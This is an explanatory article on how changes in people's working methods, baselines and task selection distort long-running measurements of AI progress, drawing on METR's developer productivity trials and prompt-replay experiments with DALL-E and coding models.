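# Separating AI progress from changes in how people use AI in long-running benchmarks

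## How people's working methods enter measurements of AI progress

Researchers track AI progress by repeating a test, or keeping a record, over months or years and comparing the results. Many of these measurements also depend on people, who use the AI during the test, serve as its point of comparison, or write the software through which the model acts. When people learn new ways of working, the result can change even if the model stays the same.

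People who have hardly used AI might take a test with a model in January, then score higher on an equivalent test with the same model in July because they have learned how to word requests, which parts of a task to hand over and which answers to check. The rise in scores would reflect their learning, not AI progress. In an interview for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), one researcher described a similar case, in which a complete novice gets little from generative AI but might succeed on the same question after six months of learning.

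In the narrow sense, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds in its glossary that these tests are typically automated and have no human subjects. In a wider sense, long-running benchmarks include trials with people and records of use, since researchers repeat those too. The capability trend is the change over time in what AI systems can do, not in what people get out of them. A work strategy is how a person uses AI on a task, including how they prompt, what they delegate, how they check results and how many agents (AI systems that act through software tools) they run at once.

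Uplift is the effect of access to an AI system on people's performance, compared with a stated alternative. Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative. To estimate it, a trial needs a control condition, which is a comparison group within the same study, such as people working without AI. A human baseline is a reference level of human performance that researchers use to compare results across studies or over time.

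### The measured result and what moves it

Write the measured result as Y(m, s, T), where m is the model, s the work strategy and T the task set. Researchers often report Y against a human baseline b, for instance as the difference Y − b. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1, that difference changes by

[Y(m₁, s₁, T₁) − b₁] − [Y(m₀, s₀, T₀) − b₀].

A change in any one of the four can produce a rise. Y increases if the model improves, if people use a better strategy with the old model, as in the case above, or if the tasks are easier or suit AI better. If researchers recruit a less skilled comparison group, b falls and the gap widens even though Y stays the same.

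The unassisted baseline can also rise and hide what the AI contributes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with and without AI help. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in the third, when the same pool of raters had more practice. In the third wave, the form of help that had previously worked best gave no statistically significant benefit. The unassisted raters served as a control within each wave, but their score rose between waves, so a series that recorded only the benefit of assistance would have shown a decline even if the AI had not got worse.

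The model (m) can also change while the measured outcome (Y) barely moves. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control order took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 out of service, and developers who had used it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mostly went back to the older Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated trade article, summarises a paper in which Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. The rate at which developers got their work merged into projects barely changed. The evidence is observational and narrow. Merged work also depends on what developers choose to attempt and on who reviews it, so the result does not show that the two models are equally capable.

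Nor do the contributions simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score as follows on one fixed task set:

| | Old work strategy | New work strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 50 | 75 |

The score rises by 35 points when both change. The new model accounts for 10 of those points under the old strategy and 20 under the new one. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who reports "the model's share" has to specify the strategy. Sometimes the old model cannot support the new strategy at all, for example when people hand whole projects to agents and the old model could not keep those agents on task. The top right cell then has no useful entry, and how to divide the gain between model and method becomes partly a matter of convention.

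### Where people enter three kinds of series

The user's strategy, s, still has a counterpart when a model is tested alone, with nobody prompting it during the task. That counterpart is engineers' skill at writing the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent. Engineers get better at this, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. Many people would reasonably call that AI progress, but it is different from a change in the model itself, m, and needs to be recorded separately.

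People's working methods also affect such tests through the human baseline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The result therefore depends on whose time METR measures or estimates, how skilled those people are and what tools they have. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and includes an appendix on task difficulty and baselining.

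*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways in which people's learning can distort a trial of people working with AI. Participants in an eight-week coding study may improve from practice alone. Those who take the same assessment twice may do better because they know its format. A new public model may appear halfway through and change how the control group works. Random assignment corrects for the first two if both groups gain equally. It does not remove the effect of learning to use the AI, because only the group with access learns that. When a second trial is run a year after the first, participants have not been randomly assigned between the two trials. By then it may also be hard to recruit a control group, because METR (2026) found that more developers now decline to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*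 (2026) pilots one alternative, in which everyone has AI and only the model differs.

Usage data record what people do with AI products, so they reflect simultaneous changes in strategies, tasks and users. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. For the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile), the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas improvements in the models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic therefore suggested that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. Neither the rise nor the fall is clear evidence of a change in the model itself.

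The closest equivalent to the January and July test in real records is Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026). People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls for model, type of use and country. Learning is a plausible explanation, but the report compares different people at one date, those who got little from Claude may have stopped using it, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

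The mix of tasks in usage records also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Success rates also varied with users' expertise. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. An influx of novices could therefore lower the average success rate even in a month when the model improved.

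### What practitioners report

The fullest account of these problems from people who run trials is the interview study by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 practitioners, each of whom had run, or was running, at least one study of how access to a large language model changes human performance. The team searched the literature, narrowed 106 articles to 10 studies that met its criteria, and wrote to their authors. It also approached people from large AI developers and others its senior members knew of in the field, and asked each interviewee to suggest more. It contacted 53 people in all. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. A sample like this can show which difficulties practitioners meet, but not how common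 they are or how large an error they cause.

The overall finding is that randomised trials assume a stable treatment and a well-defined alternative, but AI models, their users and the surrounding tools all change, sometimes during a trial. Providers may also update models without notice.

Paskov and colleagues separate controls from baselines as described above, and define a human baseline as one anchored to prevailing human capabilities or workflows. Once AI is part of ordinary work, a baseline anchored to prevailing workflows includes AI, and b rises with it. Controls have a similar but smaller problem. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had the AI assistant Copilot, so an estimate of Copilot's effect is always relative to some earlier tool.

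The practitioners stressed that AI literacy, meaning proficiency in using AI, differs between people and changes over time. If one group in a trial is more proficient than another, the difference can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. If participants are more or less skilled than the people a decision concerns, the estimate will not apply to those people. Suggested remedies include measuring proficiency at recruitment, balancing the groups on it, and training participants beforehand.

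Another interviewee called comparison over time very difficult, because the same people would be more familiar with language models six months later and would perform differently. Researchers also cannot easily rerun the old trial on a new model, since each rerun needs new participants. Paskov and colleagues nonetheless count interpreting results across models and time among the challenges for which standard remedies remain largely adequate. That seems optimistic when the goal is to measure a trend rather than produce a single estimate.

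The same interviewee raised what the study calls a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers have reason to update an old baseline because it eventually stops describing any realistic alternative. But if people with the newest AI score 50, 60 and 70 in successive years, while the updated baseline rises from 40 to 50 to 60, the reported gap stays at 10 points and doesn't show the 20-point gain in absolute performance.

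### Two questions, and whether adaptation is a distortion

One of the practitioners complained that studies conflate two questions. The first is how well people do with a given model now, Y(m, s_now, T), and the second is how well they would do with the same model if they became much better at using AI over the next few years, Y(m, s_later, T). A trial can answer the first directly, but nobody can observe the second when the model is released, so any answer to it is partly a forecast. Both differ from the capability trend, which compares different models.

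Researchers who want to measure the capability trend have good reason to treat users' adaptation as a distortion. If users improve between two model releases, the measurement attributes their learning to the later model. Adaptation also distorts forecasts, because learning to use a tool probably brings large gains early and smaller ones later. In Anthropic's coding data, most of the difference in success was between novices and intermediates, although those levels reflected knowledge of the subject more than skill with AI. Extending a trend that comes partly from early gains will overestimate progress after those gains run out.

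A model's value or danger lies in what people can do with it, and their first use of it is a poor guide to that. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes 74 studies that together showed that, on average, people and AI working together did not outperform the better of the two alone. Most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how they had done. AI explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants also got this feedback, and with worse joint performance when they did not. This pattern comes from comparing different studies, so something other than feedback may explain it, but it suggests that short trials without feedback understate what people and AI can achieve together.

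In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose measuring how people adapt to AI. They define utility as the change in a person's capability through interaction with an AI system, and they want evaluators to track it over time, including how well people perform unaided afterwards. They argue that adaptation can also be harmful, because people may come to rely too much on the system or lose skills. Their 28 deployment cases illustrate the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness but don't establish how often it occurs.

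The two camps disagree less about facts than about which quantity to measure. Paskov and colleagues similarly hold that a study can treat users' expectations about AI as a confounder or as a feature of realistic use. The camps still dispute whether the strategy s can meaningfully be held fixed when good strategies are specific to a model. If they are, comparing models at one common strategy will favour whichever model that strategy suits.

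Someone forecasting AI development, or checking a developer's claim that a new model is better, needs to know the capability trend, so they should keep strategy, tasks and baseline as constant as possible. An employer deciding whether to pay for a tool this year needs to know how much it would help its own staff at their present level of skill, compared with the tools they already have. If the employer is also deciding whether to pay for training, it needs an estimate of how much more the tool would help once staff were trained.

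Release decisions and rules on misuse depend mostly on the second question. If novices gain little from a model in a trial, that is weak evidence that the model will be harmless after the public has used it for two years. Safety thresholds written in terms of human capability also need a stated baseline, because many don't specify whether the human already has AI. Where the answer changes too fast for any one study to settle it, Paskov and colleagues recommend combining several studies of different design with forecasting and scenario analysis.

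## Why comparisons with work done without AI become unreliable

The most direct way to measure uplift is to have people do similar work with and without AI and compare the results. This requires people who are willing to work without AI and tasks they are willing to do without it. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the second, which began about six months after the first, METR ran into the refusals mentioned earlier.

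### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the first trial, which covered February to June 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on projects the developers had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

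Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. On tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out.

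To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Including F corrects for how hard the task looked in advance. The percentage change in time when developers could use AI is e^β − 1, which came to +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The plain ratio of average times gave a 34% increase, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

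Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, although it had slowed them down. Even so, their forecasts helped show which tasks AI suited. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and it disappeared on tasks where developers expected to save at least a third of their time. Both findings matter for the later trial, because developers act on such beliefs when they decide whether to take part and which tasks to submit.

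Becker and colleagues also checked for several problems that mattered more later. Developers left seven no-AI tasks and six AI-allowed tasks unfinished, and those who finished every task showed a similar slowdown of 21%. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% using recorded time and 24% using reported time. The tasks did not perfectly represent the developers' work, because METR had asked for tasks of two hours at most, and developers said theirs were on the small side of what they normally did.

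### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial kept the same basic design but cut the pay to $50 an hour. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the early-2025 trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, so METR estimated the effect separately for the two groups.

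| | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup, but this isn't clear evidence of AI progress. Both of the later intervals include zero, and the earlier estimate of +19% covers all 16 original developers, not just the ten who came back. Agentic tools such as Claude Code had also spread during 2025, so the developers' work strategies changed along with the models. Even a flawless repeat of the trial could not have separated the effects of these two changes.

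Some of the change may also reflect ordinary variation between trials. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis of the early-2025 data, allows for this by borrowing estimates of that variation from medicine and economics. On that basis, the probability that AI slowed such developers on average is only 71% to 79%. With the variation found in economics, the average effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. These ranges depend almost entirely on the borrowed figures, because a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. Still, a second trial could easily have shown a speedup even if neither the AI nor the developers had changed.

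METR called the new data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect on productivity, mainly because of selection effects. From conversations with participants, it thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

### How each failure shifts the estimate

Developers who refuse to work without AI are likely to be those who expect the most from it. If they are also the ones who gain the most, losing them makes the estimated speedup too small. METR found that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the early-2025 trial was torn about returning because they liked using AI so much.

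The developers who did take part also chose which tasks to submit. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. METR paid $50 an hour, so this developer would have earned $900 for the extra 18 hours, but that was evidently not enough to persuade them to submit such tasks. Withholding these tasks also makes the estimated speedup too small.

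The pay cut probably made both kinds of selection worse, although METR attributes most of the increase to developers' higher expectations of AI. Pay and AI both changed between the two trials, which makes their results hard to compare. A developer who would have given up AI for $150 an hour in both years, but not for $50, is missing from the later data whether or not AI has become more useful to them.

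Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose two tasks take 2 and 10 hours without AI, an average of 6 hours, and two equivalent tasks take 1 and 4 hours with it, an average of 2.5 hours. If the developer gives up on the 10-hour task, the no-AI average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to slow the work down. The forecast in METR's equation reduces this error, but only to the extent that developers could tell beforehand which tasks would be long.

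Some developers told METR that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or in the amount of testing and documentation. Comparing completion times understates AI's benefit if developers spent the time saved on extra tests, but overstates it if they accepted worse code because AI had written it. Some developers also took on different kinds of tasks that suited agents, so time saved per task is a poor guide to the value they gained.

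Working with several agents at once makes it unclear how long a task took. Suppose a developer starts an agent on task A at 10:00, works on task B until 11:00, and then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's work. Task A has taken 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 80 minutes by the clock. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI has either cut the time by two thirds or lengthened it by a third, depending on which time is counted. And if B is a no-AI task that the developer keeps interrupting to look at the agent, B will take longer and AI will look better by comparison. Developers told METR that they found it hard to report times for such work, and nobody knows whether the times they reported were too long or too short. METR judged this problem, like those of quality and unfinished tasks, to be less severe than selection, but it will probably grow as more people run several agents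 at once.

### How a real rise can look flat

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and withholds any task on which AI would save 40% of the time or more. A year later, the AI is better at all ten, and the developer follows the same rule.

| | Savings on submitted tasks (%) | Savings on withheld tasks (%) | True average | Trial's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
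| Wave 1 | −10, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 | 50, 60, 70 | 25% | 10% |
| Wave 2 | −5, 5, 10, 15, 25 | 40, 50, 65, 75, 80 | 36% | 10% |

In wave 1, the average saving is 25% across all ten tasks, but only 10% across the seven that remain without the three withheld tasks. By wave 2, the average across all ten has risen to 36%, but two more tasks have crossed the developer's threshold, and the remaining five again average 10%. A series built on these trials would show no change. If logarithms are averaged instead, as in METR's equation, the true saving rises from 30% to 44% while the estimate stays at about 11%.

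Randomisation cannot repair this, because the coin flip only decides how the developer does the tasks that they submit. If w is the share of tasks withheld, h the average saving on them and s the average saving on submitted tasks, the estimate is too low by

w × (h − s).

That is 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 15 points in wave 1 and 0.5 × (62 − 10) = 26 points in wave 2. Because this developer submits only tasks with savings below 40%, the estimate can never reach 40%, however good the AI becomes. The same arithmetic applies to developers who refuse to take part, with w as the share of developers missing.

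The 30% and 50% in this example are shares of tasks. METR's figures of 30% to 50% are shares of developers who withheld at least some tasks, so the share of tasks missing from its trial was probably smaller.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its late-2025 estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. That is true only if the tasks and people missing from the data gain more from AI than those included, and no other error inflates the estimate by as much.

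Some evidence suggests that the missing tasks would gain more. In the early-2025 trial, tasks with higher forecast savings showed less slowdown. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, found a similar pattern in the later data, which METR has published. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% for the rest. In a further model that let the effect differ between developers, the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

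These figures suggest that developers can predict to some extent where AI helps, and therefore that withholding tasks biases the estimate downwards. But they are weak evidence of the bias's size. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because higher cut-offs seemed to give a bigger contrast, and reported no measure of uncertainty. A cut-off in minutes also tends to select long tasks, so task length might explain part of the difference.

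If the withheld tasks resembled the submitted ones with high expected gains, however, and AI sped them up by 12%, the true average would be only 9%, compared with the estimate of 6%, even if developers had withheld half of all their tasks. The average could be higher only if the missing tasks or people were unlike most of those in the data. TFD tried a deliberately generous scenario in which half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. This gave a speedup of about 20%. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, so half is probably too high. But the developer who compared two hours with twenty described a saving of 90%. If one task in ten were like that and never reached the trial, a measured saving of 6% would correspond to a true saving of about 14%.

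Other errors could have made AI look better than it was. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that developers' unaided skills decline as they rely more on AI, in which case part of the measured speedup would come from slower work without AI. One participant in the late-2025 trial compared doing too much by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could reflect either declining skill or just impatience. Developers also knew when they were not allowed to use AI, and people who resent that restriction may work more slowly. Leaving the time spent supervising an agent out of reported times would also inflate the speedup.

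METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, since refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks all lower the estimated speedup, and there is direct testimony for each. But the estimate is not a strict lower bound. The intervals for both groups of developers extend to a 9% slowdown, and they account only for chance variation, not the errors described above. Returning developers probably gained more from AI in late 2025 than in early 2025, but the trials cannot establish how much more.

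### Control groups that use AI anyway

Selection removes people and tasks from a trial, but comparisons also become unreliable when people stay in the control group and use AI anyway, which they can do by opening a chatbot in another window. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected this to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually have no way of getting the drug.

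In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of tasks that were supposed to be done without AI. They found AI use in 3 of them (about 6%), and at least one case appeared to be accidental.

If control group members who secretly use AI gain as much from it as the treatment group does, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the share of the control group who don't use it. Suppose AI raises scores by 20 points and 6% of the control group secretly use it. The measured gain will be 18.8 points. If a year later AI raises scores by 25 points but a quarter of the control group use it, the measured gain will again be about 18.8 points. As with withheld tasks, better AI gives people more reason to depart from the study design, which can hide the improvement.

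What counts as "no AI" also changes over time, even when participants follow the rules. METR let developers use search engines in 2025, while acknowledging that these sometimes rely on AI. *ChatGPT* (2026), a coding study with five people in each group, barred the control group even from reading the AI-written overviews that appear above search results. If a study allows web search, its control group therefore gets more help each year as search engines add AI features, unless the researchers block them.

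The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested several remedies:

- Monitor the control group's use of AI, and exclude people who break the rules.
- Offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.
- Keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from different places, so that they don't exchange tips.
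- Provide restricted laptops, or block AI sites on the network.
- Reward people for complying, rather than relying only on catching those who don't.

Blocking access to AI is the most reliable of these methods in a laboratory but the least practical when developers work on their own machines for weeks. A bonus for good performance makes the task more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Excluding people after the fact can replace the contamination with a selection effect. If those most drawn to AI are removed from the control group while people like them stay in the treatment group, the two groups are no longer comparable.

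Comparing participants by assigned group, then correcting for the share who broke the rules, is usually better. If 10% of the control group and everyone in the treatment group used AI, the correction divides the measured effect by 0.9, which raises it by about 11%. This assumes that researchers detected all the cheating and that those who cheated gained as much from AI as anyone else. If monitoring improves between two trials, that alone can change the corrected effect.

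### Can the design be repaired?

METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive trials and possibly paying more, both of which should reduce selection bias. A developer who will not give up AI for two months might do so for two days, and a high enough rate would persuade some of those who refused at $50 an hour. Returning to $150 an hour would also remove one difference from the early-2025 trial. But keeping the sample complete will get harder as AI improves, because developers will give up more by working without it. Short trials also exclude long projects, where running several agents may help most, and higher pay doesn't address differences in quality or ambiguous time.

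METR also proposes randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would no longer have to worry about whether they will be allowed to use AI on each task. But METR acknowledges that selection among developers would get worse, since volunteers would have to accept the chance of doing all their work without AI. Developers in the no-AI group could still quit, or put off the tasks they most want AI for until the trial is over.

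Randomising by developer also makes the estimate less precise. If each developer does m tasks, and differences between developers account for a share ρ of the variation in task times, the effective number of tasks is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The late-2025 trial had about 14 tasks per developer, so if ρ were 0.2, its 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. The loss might be smaller in practice, because Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little once they accounted for the forecasts. Differences in how much AI helps each developer would still add uncertainty.

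In any design, researchers could ask developers to log every task they withhold, along with their forecasts for it. Researchers could then measure what share of tasks is missing and whether that share is growing, but not how much time AI would have saved on those tasks. Setting the same task for everyone prevents withholding, but researchers still need people who will do it without AI. They could instead reuse no-AI times from an earlier year, though those times may no longer reflect what people can do. METR has also surveyed technical workers about how much AI helps them, which requires nobody to give it up but relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in early 2025. METR's fixed-task pilot gives everyone access to AI, so it needs no group working without it.

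## Replaying old prompts on new models

Replay also doesn't require a comparison group that works without AI. Researchers take prompts that people wrote for one model and run them on another. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the results beyond chance comes from the model rather than from people learning to use it better.

### Filling the table

A full replay has four steps:

1. Give the same tasks to two similar groups of people, one using the old model and one using the new, and save everything they write.
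2. Run the old-model group's prompts through the new model, and the new-model group's prompts through the old one.
3. Run each group's prompts through its own model again at about the same time, in case the provider has changed either model since step 1.
4. Score all the outputs in the same way.

This gives four results. Call the old and new models m₀ and m₁, and the prompts that people wrote for them s₀ and s₁. With the tasks fixed, the total gain splits into two parts:

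Y(m₁, s₁) − Y(m₀, s₀) = [Y(m₁, s₀) − Y(m₀, s₀)] + [Y(m₁, s₁) − Y(m₁, s₀)]

The first bracket is the model effect, which is what the new model adds when people's prompts stay as they were. The second is the strategy effect, which is what the new prompts add on the new model. Researchers could equally change the strategy first:

Y(m₁, s₁) − Y(m₀, s₀) = [Y(m₀, s₁) − Y(m₀, s₀)] + [Y(m₁, s₁) − Y(m₀, s₁)]

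With the invented scores from the earlier example, which rose from 40 to 75 when both model and strategy changed, the two orders give different shares:

| Order of change | Model effect | Strategy effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 50 − 40 = 10 | 75 − 50 = 25 | 35 |
| Strategy first | 75 − 55 = 20 | 55 − 40 = 15 | 35 |
| Average of the two | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The two orders give different answers because the new strategy adds 10 points more on the new model than on the old one. Those 10 points are credited to whichever factor is changed second. Averaging the two orders gives half to each factor. This treats both factors alike and still adds up to the total, but it is a convention and can hide how far apart the two orders are. Researchers should therefore publish all four results.

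The research question sometimes determines whether to change the model or people's habits first. Researchers should change the model first if they want to know what a new model would do for people who keep their old habits. Changing the habits first shows what people would lose if they had to go back to the old model with the habits they have now.

### Image models: the DALL-E experiments

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports all four results for two of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image model. Each person worked on one of 15 pictures and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The models kept no memory of earlier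 prompts, and participants knew this. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, without telling them which. OpenAI's default was automatic rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 reworded each prompt, typically adding detail, before DALL-E 3 received it. In the plain DALL-E 3 group, the researchers used a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it.

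To score a prompt, Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from it and compared each with the target using CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two images, their cosine similarity is

u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. The score was the average over the ten images. A second measure, designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

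People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the difference in length grew over successive attempts, although nobody had told them that their model could handle more detail. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 did better by another 0.0079, or 48%. (The estimates come from separate regressions, so they don't add up exactly.)

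This roughly even split depends on whether the model or the prompts are changed first. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 prompts scored 0.0020 higher than the DALL-E 2 prompts, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jahani and colleagues report the first row below, and the other two follow from their figures.

| Order of change | Model effect | Strategy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0079 (48%) |
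| Prompts first | 0.0144 (88%) | 0.0020 (12%) |
| Average of the two | 0.0114 (70%) | 0.0050 (30%) |

So users' adaptation accounts for between an eighth and about half of the gain. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them. The split is also imprecise. The 0.0079 has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Even in the first order, users' adaptation could account for anything from less than a tenth to about nine tenths of the gain.

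Because assignment was random, the new model caused the whole gain, including the part that came through better prompts. In a series that runs for years, people also learn from colleagues, courses and other models, so some of the difference between s₀ and s₁ would have arisen without the new model. Replay can separate the prompts' contribution from the model's, but it can't show why the prompts improved. If different kinds of people wrote the two sets of prompts, the strategy effect includes that difference too.

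Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, with a confidence interval from 40% to 76%. People whose prompts were rewritten still beat those with DALL-E 2, but only by 0.0069. GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't suit the task of copying a particular picture. Anyone replaying prompts later therefore needs a record of both what people typed and hidden steps like this one.

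In mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same three conditions, in which 1,857 people designed a logo for an invented organisation. One was a family brewery in Vermont, whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to compare the logos with, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chose the better of two logos in nearly 21 million comparisons. The researchers turned its choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In the usual form of that model, a logo with score βᵢ beats one with score βⱼ with probability

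e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

DALL-E 3 raised the average score by 0.81, or 0.57 standard deviations. This time, running the old prompts on the new model produced 93% of the gain. The new prompts added the other 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also made almost no difference on DALL-E 2, so it hardly matters whether the model or the prompts are changed first. Automatic prompt rewriting made no significant difference either.

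People again wrote prompts about 25% longer, so they adapted in much the same way, but they gained little from it. This is probably because each accurate detail in the copying task brings the image closer to the target, while a logo can be good in many ways and an extra detail may only make it different. But the experiments also took place 18 months apart and measured quality differently. Human raters often disagreed about which logo was better, and an AI judge that misses fine differences would understate the benefit of better prompts.

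### Do prompts carry over between language models?

These experiments used DALL-E 2 (2022) and DALL-E 3 (2023), so they are weak evidence about how much of the improvement in current models' results comes from the model and how much from prompting. Recent work on language models mostly compares standard prompting techniques or software-optimised prompts rather than prompts written by ordinary users, but it can still show how much the effect of changing the model depends on the prompt.

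In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran the same coding prompts on older and newer models. Some prompts contained only the request, while others added two worked examples or a mixture of correct and incorrect explanations. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 195, averaged over three runs.

| | Request only | With worked examples | With correct and incorrect explanations |
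|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |

GPT-4o solved one more task than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the prompt contained only the request, but five fewer when it included worked examples. The newer Qwen model's lead over the older one grew from less than one task to nine when the prompt included explanations. These models are also old, and differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. But an evaluator who had tested only one kind of prompt could have reported progress, stagnation or decline, depending on which one they chose.

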